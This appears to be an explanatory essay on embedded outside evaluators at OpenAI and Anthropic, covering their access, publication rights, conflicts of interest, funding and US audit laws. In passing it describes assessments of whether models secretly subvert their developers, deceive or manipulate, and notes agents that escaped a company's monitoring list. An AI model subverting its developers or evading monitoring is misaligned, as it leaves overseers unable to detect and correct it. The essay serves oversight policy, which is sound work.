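OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluators on 16 November. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control".

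Apollo will send six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. It will examine four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

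METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample saved copies of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet agreed on its scope.

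Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail, including who pays for what. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will use its own software to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some. According to the newsletter thezvi, this looks much like contract work.

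| Evaluator | Payment | Who selects | Access | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's general rule is to take no fee | Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Under way since October | METR decides, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unconfirmed | Anthropic | Narrow review of one chapter of a risk report | One review, possibly more | Anthropic must approve |
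| Faculty at Anthropic | Unconfirmed | Anthropic | Under negotiation in October | Unconfirmed | Under negotiation in October |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unconfirmed | OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved employees | Four months | Two reports, subject to redactions and rules on what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | METR's general rule is to take no fee | OpenAI | Records and saved models from one training run | First phase covers one run | METR can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
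| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Six weeks from early December | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can redact it and bars results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unconfirmed | OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unconfirmed | Some findings, as the work progresses |

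METR appears in the table twice, with much broader access at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Its skill and its record of keeping secrets are the same in both places, so the difference comes from the companies' choices about how much to show.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Transluce, one of the four organisations that accepted the terms, says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, makes the same complaint about the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the Slack messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

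Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI's own announcement supports part of the criticism. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In October, METR had called for a broad survey of misbehaviour, ideally with the kind of access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have.

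OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the evaluators have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for timely safety claims. That may be true, but it is narrower than what Altman promised. Unlike an employee, an evaluator with a fixed list of materials has to ask before following a problem into a system that nobody thought to include in the assignment.

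This matters most for claims about the whole company. In the monitoring example, an engineer needed the scheduler's records to find agents missing from the company's list. Transluce can request more access as it goes and will report which requests OpenAI refused, so readers will know about some of the gaps. But it can only request things it knows about, and it might have learned of others from internal messages. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

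### What employees can tell evaluators

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves in advance which employees the evaluators may interview. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people it has not already approved.

Apollo also can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that agents started under personal keys are missing from the company's list. Apollo could treat the remark as a lead and publish the finding if it found those agents in other records. If it didn't, and OpenAI refused to attest to the information, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn what the engineer had said.

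Attestation is useful because employees can be wrong, or may know only one of several systems, and a formal statement commits the company to an answer that someone can later check. It works less well as a condition of publication, because it gives the company a say over the remarks it least wants published. The requirement to involve OpenAI may also discourage people from approaching the evaluators. Boeing's unit members faced a similar obstacle when managers stood between them and FAA specialists.

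Employees also had reason to be cautious because in October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. The researchers later said they feared OpenAI was backing away from its promise on embedded evaluators.

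One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that carried out the investigation. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

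People who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly, and a company has to be able to discipline staff who leak secrets. But even if these dismissals were justified, other employees now have to guess how much they can safely tell an evaluator. If they say less, the evaluator's findings could suffer without anyone interfering with the evaluator.

### Why access can work like pay

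Some evaluators refuse fees so that companies can't buy a favourable report. METR has said for years that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free model access and computing credits. Transluce is doing its pilot at OpenAI without payment. Both still need companies to give them access, and may have little left to evaluate if they lose it.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Tirole's model allows for rewards such as access. But access could influence even evaluators who care nothing about money, because they need it to do good, and the model doesn't show this.

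Suppose an evaluator expects to find ten serious defects next year if it works inside the company, but only two from outside. It has just found a defect, and publishing it would carry a 20% chance of losing access for the year. If it publishes, it can expect to find 1.6 fewer defects on average (20% of eight), so an evaluator that wants to expose as many defects as possible might keep quiet about this one. If it reasons the same way every time, it will never report a serious defect.

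METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. It then redacted non-public information from their report.

The researchers said they had also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave. But they said the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

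This is the clearest evidence so far that future access can affect a report. It doesn't show that METR and Redwood hid a defect, and they deserve credit for the admission. The earlier formula, d(1 − s), counts a defect as either reported or not, so it wouldn't capture a serious finding that was reported in milder language.

The time limits and the size of the task probably affected the findings too. The researchers had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as much worse than people's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A longer stay would have left more time to check it.

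In several of the new arrangements, the next step also depends on the company. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. METR's broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still needs an agreed scope, and SecureBio may move beyond Anthropic's bottom tier. Starting small is sensible when neither side has done this before, but evaluators will write their first reports while the company decides how much to show them next time.

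### Who controls the text

Company approval of outside evaluations was common before the new programmes began. METR (2026) disclosed in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required "review and approval" of the post. A lawyer might need to check it for confidential information, but it is harder to see why a communications department should approve a safety evaluation.

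According to Reuters, two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators. A week later, it announced that METR had the right to publish without a veto.

Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate, it said. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

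Companies have good reasons to protect some information. An evaluator with wide access might take valuable methods to a competitor, and published details could help someone misuse a model. Anthropic says that information about its computing and training is commercially sensitive, and that some of its safety work could help malicious actors. Its solution is to show evaluators a lot in private, in exchange for their evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

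To limit how much any one of its employees could leak, METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. Reuters reports that the companies have also discussed having their own staff watch embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Having staff watch could discourage company employees from speaking frankly, because a colleague would be listening. The bar on working at two companies seems reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would stop METR from working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the public would lose a useful way to compare them. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also includes cool-off periods among its protocols.

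One person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as a trade secret may also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. Apollo's agreement partly addresses this problem by ruling out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But OpenAI may still redact the evidence for a conclusion, and readers must then decide how far to trust Apollo.

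Under its agreement, Transluce gives its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take complaints about access to the committee. But it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if the worst behaviour appears in one of those.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On 18 September, before the companies had settled any of these terms, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is a group of twelve research organisations. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who stood to gain if embedded evaluation expanded. By October, more than 200 people had signed.

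The letter would bar AI companies from owning or governing the organisations that evaluate them. Under its terms, evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, accept no reward that depends on their findings, and disclose and reduce other conflicts of interest. Faculty would have trouble meeting the condition on other business because of Accenture's partnership with Anthropic. These terms would allow a flat fee for the evaluation, but the auditors in Gujarat show that a company can reward leniency by choosing whom to hire next.

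For future work, the letter separately calls for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that gives evaluators confidence they will survive an unflattering report. It also asks companies to give evaluators full editorial control, access like that of senior employees, private conversations with staff and direct communication with the board. The letter says redactions should have a time limit and cover only intellectual property, customer data, privacy, security and public safety.

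METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to these terms, while OpenAI's arrangements provide much less access than the terms require. Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition to enforce at either company. Outsiders can see a lawsuit or a cancelled contract, but a company can also retaliate by letting an arrangement expire and giving a plausible reason, as a Boeing manager could for a smaller pay rise.

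The Forum also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, for evaluations by outside organisations. Under section 2.2, the company whose system is being tested must have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest. Section 2.4 requires them to disclose potential conflicts in each evaluation, including shareholdings and whether anyone on the team also works for the company or a direct competitor.

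### Donors, past jobs and future jobs

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's members are less independent than they appear. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and give to charities, those charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether the public would trust a safety group with the same ties to BP and Shell. His map of the connections isn't exhaustive, and he built it with a lot of help from AI.

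After he published this, people involved with the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. He responded with a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which goes through the standard's gaps.

| AEF-1 provision | What it covers | Bak-Coleman's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2.2 | Control of the evaluator by the company under evaluation | Doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor |
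| Section 2.4 | Disclosure of potential conflicts | Misses many ties through family, friends and colleagues |
| Section 2.4(3) | Disclosure of shareholdings, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator | Disclosure doesn't prevent the arrangement |
| Section 2.4(5) | Staff who currently also work for the company or a direct competitor | Misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |

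Bak-Coleman's example of a tie to a competitor is Goodfire, which received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and is now evaluating OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but wouldn't bar it from evaluating OpenAI. Bak-Coleman has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The Information, as quoted by thezvi, reports that OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

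His examples about employment are more revealing. A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't show the recent job. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but the answer to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment was "No", which was accurate because the question doesn't cover prospective jobs.

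Scientific journals commonly ask about past ties as well as current ones. *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. A similar rule for evaluators would be easy to adopt, since disclosing a recent job doesn't stop someone from joining the evaluation team. Banning everyone with past ties would exclude many of the engineers who understand these systems, because they learned about them at an AI company. Excluding someone with a pending job offer from the company is easier to justify, because they could be negotiating a salary with the people whose work they are judging, and removing one person would rarely cripple an evaluation.

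Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluation, and that it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Both are harder problems than past employment. Readers can be told that an evaluator hopes to be invited back, but disclosure doesn't remove that incentive.

Transluce discloses more about its donors than AEF-1's conflict questions appear to require. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donations came with no conditions on their use, and none of its revenue came directly from AI companies. Still, employees of two companies Transluce might evaluate provided 38% of its revenue, and those who own shares could lose money from a harsh report on their employer or gain from one on its rival.

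The percentages also leave out some of the donors who worry Bak-Coleman, because they cover only people who worked for an AI developer when they gave, not former employees or outside investors. Transluce refuses funding that comes with editorial control and holds no shares in AI developers. It also bars staff from evaluating a developer if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse. It may accept payment for evaluations in future but would disclose it. Apollo Research says it similarly removes people with a financial interest in a company from its evaluations of that company.

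METR asks its staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed. It then asks whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman thinks the whole network of donors, charities and evaluators fails that test. He expects defenders to answer that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. That would remove some financial motives but not friendships or hopes of a future job.

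His evidence shows connections, not biased findings, and nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI evaluators. But much weaker ties swayed the forensic experts in Murrie and colleagues' experiment. Years of shared employers, friends and donors probably have some effect, and that effect could be sincere agreement about which risks matter.

### A review that disagreed with the company

At least one evaluator has publicly rejected a company's argument while depending on that company for access. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the company's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* disagreed with the reasoning: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

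METR (2026) published the original review and an updated version in May, with an appendix explaining the differences. The updated version took into account changes Anthropic planned to make to the public report. METR expected Anthropic to make roughly those changes, and promised a further review if other changes affected its opinion. The original version shows what METR thought before it considered the planned changes.

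The review shows that an evaluator without a guaranteed right of access can still criticise the company that grants that access. Five months after the review, Anthropic gave METR the broadest access of any of its evaluators. A critical review can even help a company that wants to appear open to scrutiny, because it makes later favourable reviews more believable.

But METR concluded that Anthropic had not made its case, and a company can accept that criticism more easily than a finding that its model is dangerous. Anthropic could respond by improving the report. It would have a much stronger reason to object to a finding that forced it to delay a profitable model, and METR would have a stronger reason to worry about losing access. METR also relied partly on documents that Anthropic had not made public, so outsiders can read its conclusion but can't fully check the evidence.

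## Making the company pay without letting it choose

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own evaluators. A government could end this practice by making AI companies pay for evaluations while someone else chooses the evaluators. Taxpayers wouldn't have to fund the work, and evaluators wouldn't have to please the company to be hired again.

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) look for models in finance, the clothing industry and air-pollution research, then propose a compulsory fund for AI. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed outside body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Uma Kalkar and Rumman Chowdhury work for Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that might compete for the fund's contracts.

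### Reviews that the regulator orders

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), can order a review of a firm's activities by an independent expert, called a "skilled person". The firm always pays, but according to Kalkar and colleagues, either the FCA or the firm can appoint the reviewer.

A reviewer the FCA appoints has little to gain from pleasing the firm, at least in this line of work, because the FCA will also make the next appointment. The firm's payment is then much like a fee for being regulated. A reviewer the firm appoints is more like the auditors in Gujarat, who won business from factories by being lenient. The FCA's involvement should still help, since the FCA ordered the review and can compare the result with other reviewers' work, but it has to be able to recognise a weak report.

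An AI overseer would face the same difficulty when writing the instructions. If it ordered a review of a company's monitoring without asking for a comparison with the scheduler's records, a reviewer could test only the agents on the company's list and still follow the instructions.

The regulator also needs a reason to order a skilled-person review, and Kalkar and colleagues note that an AI version would need a defined threshold for ordering one. A defect that nobody suspects wouldn't reach the threshold, so these reviews work better as a second opinion than as the main check. Kalkar and colleagues propose using them that way, with a panel of other IVOs reviewing disputed findings.

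### Meta's Oversight Board

An irrevocable trust pays for Meta's Oversight Board, so Meta can't take back the $130 million it initially put in to cover six years (nearly $22 million a year). The trust's legal entity holds the members' contracts, and neither Meta nor anyone else can end one without the consent of a separate group of trustees, who serve fixed terms.

The Board still depends on Meta's money. Meta contributes periodically, and the Board announced another contribution in May 2026. If Meta stopped contributing, the Board would eventually have to close.

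The trust therefore protects the Board less as its money runs down. When it holds six years of funding, members who annoy Meta risk only money they won't need for years, but when it holds six months' worth, they risk next year's budget. A binding duty on Meta to refill the trust whenever it held less than, say, three years' spending would help, because Meta would never be deciding whether to renew the funding while the Board was deciding a difficult case.

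Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, recommend a similar body for AI companies. Both are members of the Board, so they have an interest in its reputation. They report that it has issued more than 200 binding decisions on whether Meta must remove a post or leave it up, and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part.

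Anyone can check whether Meta has obeyed a decision by looking at whether the post is still there. Recommendations can be much harder to check. If the Board asked Meta to change how its software treats a certain kind of post, someone would need Meta's data to find out whether Meta had made the change and whether it had worked.

That difference would matter more at an AI company, where most of the important claims are about software and records that outsiders can't see. Yoshino and Lemos list the minimum conditions for an AI oversight body, including irrevocable funding, staggered fixed terms, removal of members only for cause, and published decisions with reasons. The list doesn't include engineers or a right to inspect the company's systems. A body that met all their conditions could be very hard for the company to punish and still have to rely on the company's own account of technical matters.

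They also criticise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose appointees now hold a majority on the company's board. Its governing agreement isn't public, and shareholders retain powers to override the trust. The trust has more formal power over Anthropic than the Oversight Board has over Meta, but its trustees serve one-year terms, so those who want to stay need to be reappointed every year.

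A trust also needs a company willing to set one up. The International Accord, which works on factory safety in the clothing industry, splits the cost among many brands on a sliding scale, but only brands that sign it have to pay. The Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution, receives money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its research and review committees work independently of the funders and of each other. Both arrangements reduce dependence on any single company, but neither compels a company to take part.

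### A compulsory common fund

Kalkar and colleagues want a law to remove that choice. Companies would pay an evaluation fee in advance, and the authorities could take legal action against any that didn't pay. The fee would depend on the expected work, including how complex the assessment is and how much access it needs. There is a precedent in American accounting, where public companies and broker-dealers must fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms.

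A fund administrator would collect the money. It would be part of the body that licenses IVOs but have its own governance, in which companies and evaluators would have no role. A public authority would approve its budget and fees, and an independent auditor would check its accounts every year.

To win an assignment, an IVO would submit a plan stating the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needs. A committee would first reject plans that fell short on methods, expertise, staffing or security. It would then compare prices among the rest, because a fund that only looked for the lowest bid would reward evaluators for doing less.

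The IVO would set out what access it needs, and the licensing body would decide whether the request was proportionate. If the company objected, it would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator could make a binding decision. If the IVO still didn't get the evidence, it could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding records.

| Task | Who decides | What the company can do |
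|---|---|---|
| Collect the fee | The fund administrator, within a budget that a public authority approves | Pay in advance |
| Select the IVO | A committee with fixed terms and rules on conflicts of interest | Object to a documented conflict or lack of qualifications |
| Direct the work | The IVO, under a plan approved before testing | Propose other ways to provide the evidence |
| Settle disputes over access | An arbitrator | Argue its case, then comply |
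| Pay the IVO | The fund administrator | Nothing |
| Suspend or remove an IVO | The licensing body | Dispute a finding, which a panel of other IVOs would review |

The fund would pay in instalments, for example when the IVO finished collecting data, when it delivered an evidence package that others could inspect, and when it submitted the final assessment. To be paid, the IVO would have to use certified evaluators and follow its approved plan or justify any changes to it. It couldn't earn more for a favourable report or for finding more failures. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, because Kalkar and colleagues worry that seeing them could affect its impartiality.

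These rules remove the incentive to stay silent but do little to reward skill. An evaluator who follows a mediocre plan exactly earns the same as one who notices something important. Bova and colleagues found a similar problem with flat fees in their simulation. Kalkar and colleagues rely on later quality reviews to fix it, in which the licensing body would examine some assessments at random, along with those that carried the highest stakes or drew credible complaints. An IVO with poor results would get fewer assignments, have to redo work at its own expense, or lose its licence.

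For that to work, reviewers have to find out what the evaluator missed, and reading the file often won't reveal it. The proposal sets aside a protected reserve for repeating tests, much like the back-checks in Gujarat, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto them. The Gujarat researchers also tied pay to the results in their second year, which the proposal doesn't do. A modest bonus for agreeing with the repeat tests would give IVOs a more direct reason to be accurate. The bonus would be harder to run for AI than it was in Gujarat, because two competent teams may disagree about what an AI test result means.

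The approved plan could also delay an engineer who, halfway through, discovers a problem it doesn't cover. Kalkar and colleagues allow further exploration if the report separates it from the planned tests, but the licensing body would review any resulting change to the scope or budget. A small allowance for unplanned work would let the engineer investigate without waiting for that review.

Most of the bodies in this proposal don't exist yet or lack the necessary powers. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge this, and want governments to phase in the requirements as evaluation methods improve.

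### Limiting the damage when companies do the hiring

Until someone builds such a fund, companies will probably keep hiring their own evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes rules for this arrangement. Lead auditors shouldn't directly own shares in the company they audit, and other team members who do should disclose it. People who recently worked at the company could do narrow technical tasks for the team but not lead it. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for the auditor that accepts the weakest access or reporting rights.

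Another of its rules is that auditors shouldn't depend too much on any one client. In other fields, regulators often start to worry when a client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator that worked equally for five AI companies would get 20% of its fees from each, which is above both thresholds. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15%. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take other kinds of clients as well.

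With a common fund, evaluators would no longer depend on individual companies, but an evaluator with no other work would get all its income from the fund.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also considers payment by insurers, by business customers in high-stakes industries, through a regulator's pool, or through an industry levy. It recommends none of these because there is little evidence on how well they work, though it calls for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. It describes insurers as promising because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. That should make them want strict evaluators, but only for harms their policies cover. An insurer that excludes AI-enabled attacks, for example, has little reason to pay someone to look for them.

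### Who chooses under American law

American lawmakers have begun to regulate AI evaluators, but the main laws and bills leave the choice with the company.

| Law or bill | Status | Who chooses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; annual audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer may pay, but not according to the results |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; licensing criteria due by 2028 | The client, if it wants an assessment | The company under assessment may pay market rates, but not according to the results |
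| California AB 1405 | Enacted; compulsory register of auditors from 2029 | The client, from the register | The client |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill in committee | The developer | The developer may pay |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Bill in committee | The developer, from federally licensed IVOs | Unconfirmed |

Illinois has the strongest requirement so far. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the Act's rules on managing and disclosing catastrophic risks, and can see all materials reasonably necessary for that. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI don't require independent audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next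 phase of AI regulation* (2026).

The Act bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but it doesn't define that term. It is unclear, for instance, whether Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would prevent Accenture's subsidiary Faculty from auditing Anthropic. Under the audit provision, the state doesn't have to approve the auditor, and a developer that received a harsh report in 2028 could hire a different auditor in 2029 without explaining why.

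The developer also controls the published text. It has 30 days to post a summary and a copy of the report, and it may redact trade secrets and information that could harm security or public safety. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. State officials also receive a redacted copy. The developer can bind the auditor to confidentiality. The audit provision doesn't give the auditor a right to comment on the redactions, though METR has that right under a voluntary agreement with Anthropic.

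Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. Audits are partly meant to be used this way, but the risk also gives a company more reason to choose a lenient auditor.

California's SB 813 creates a licence but no demand for it. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate IVOs and write procedures for suspending them, including for conflicts of interest. IVOs must report changes in their funding every year. They may take payment from the company they assess at "reasonable market rates", which should prevent the company from disguising a bribe as an unusually generous fee, but the company can still offer the prospect of more work at the normal rate.

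SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire an IVO. One reason to hire one is that an audit that met a standard identified under the law counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. A company that buys an audit for use in court will want one it can pass, so a lot depends on the agency's standards and on whether it removes IVOs that pass everyone.

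AB 1405 regulates the auditors' conduct. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with the state's AI rules, according to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct, and auditors will have to show their registration number in their advertising. The advertising rule is sensible, but it also shows that California expects auditors to compete for clients.

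Registered auditors may not seek or negotiate a job with a company while they are auditing it. This rule would cover a case like that of the METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic during an assessment, if the assessment counted as an audit under the law. Earlier versions of the bill would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Lawmakers replaced these fixed periods with a general ban on interests that could reasonably be expected to impair independence, which leaves more room for argument.

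The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a national scheme, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that an IVO would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework is good enough, while an auditor would check whether the developer follows it. Separating these jobs is useful because a company can fully follow a weak framework.

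The developer would hire its own compliance auditor, under much the same ban on financial interests as in Illinois. It would also hire its own IVO, but only one that the Commerce Department had licensed and judged independent of the AI industry.

The bill would require the department to revoke an IVO's licence if a model that the IVO had verified turned out not to have adequate protection against catastrophic risk. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to make it. An IVO that stayed silent to keep one client would therefore risk losing all of them. This would give the contractor in the earlier example a much stronger reason to report the defect.

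But the threat works only if the department can discover the defect, and inadequate protection may be hard to prove. The bill treats protection as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and honest experts could easily disagree about that. Another federal proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would weaken IVOs' incentive to be careful. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would protect them from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct.

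Connecticut comes closer to taking the choice away from the company. A voluntary pilot it enacted in May 2026 lets the state approve up to five IVOs. Such a short list gives a company less chance to shop around, though it may still be able to choose the most lenient IVO on it.

### Would an assigned evaluator know enough?

A committee may assign an evaluator who knows less about a company's systems than the one the company would have picked. For example, in a six-week assessment, a newcomer might spend two weeks learning the company's tools, leaving four for testing. A returning evaluator might need half a week to catch up, leaving five and a half weeks for testing, or 38% more.

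A fund could cover that cost. In this example, a contract of seven and a half weeks would give the newcomer as much testing time as the returning evaluator, for 25% more working time. The fund could also keep each evaluator at a company for several years before replacing it, so that it pays for this learning time less often. Short and colleagues' results on repeat visits suggest that some turnover is still worth paying for.

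Evaluators also need the company's cooperation to learn about the system, and a company may be less forthcoming with an evaluator it didn't want. Kalkar and colleagues give an example from Michigan, where the state's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its own software. When the state auditor asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely data, which hampered later audits. An assigned evaluator without an enforceable right to records could face the same problem.

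Finding enough qualified people may be the hardest part. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on safety evaluations of advanced AI. Many of them have ties to the companies. Rules that exclude everyone with such ties may leave a committee with nobody suitable to assign, but without any exclusions it may assign someone with a stake in the result.

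A small pool also gives companies a way to regain some control. Suppose six evaluators qualify for a job and one is lenient. A random draw would pick the lenient one 17% of the time. If the company got three of the strict ones disqualified by pointing to old jobs or gaps in their experience, the chance would double to 33%. Companies need a right to object to a real conflict of interest, but the committee should publish how often each company uses it.

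### Could the companies capture the fund?

A fund administrator could come to favour the companies that pay into the fund, because it would deal with the same few every year and they would have far more money and technical staff. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies give technical advice on the terms of each assignment, but not vote on who gets it. That advice could still influence the choice. If the terms required experience with one company's internal tools, for example, only evaluators that the company had already invited in could apply.

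Companies could also weaken the fund by keeping fees low. Even strict evaluators would then have time only for the basic tests, as with the cheap audits in Gujarat.

The evaluators might also capture the fund, since they would benefit from higher fees, longer assignments and licensing rules that keep out competitors. Kalkar and colleagues also cite a warning that evaluators and AI company staff share so many schools of thought about risk that the field could become a "monoculture". Rotating assignments among evaluators with the same blind spots would do little to improve detection.

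If the companies captured the administrator, the damage could be worse than under the current system. A company that chooses a lenient evaluator today affects only its own assessment, but a captured administrator could assign lenient evaluators to the whole industry. People would also trust the results more, because the companies would appear to have had no say in choosing the evaluators.

Drawing lots would make this harder. The committee would list the evaluators who were good enough for an assignment, and one of them would be chosen at random, as in the Gujarat experiment. The fund would sometimes miss the best candidate. But anyone trying to influence the outcome would have to get unsuitable evaluators onto the list or keep good ones off it, and both are easier for outsiders to spot than a preference for one qualified bidder over another.

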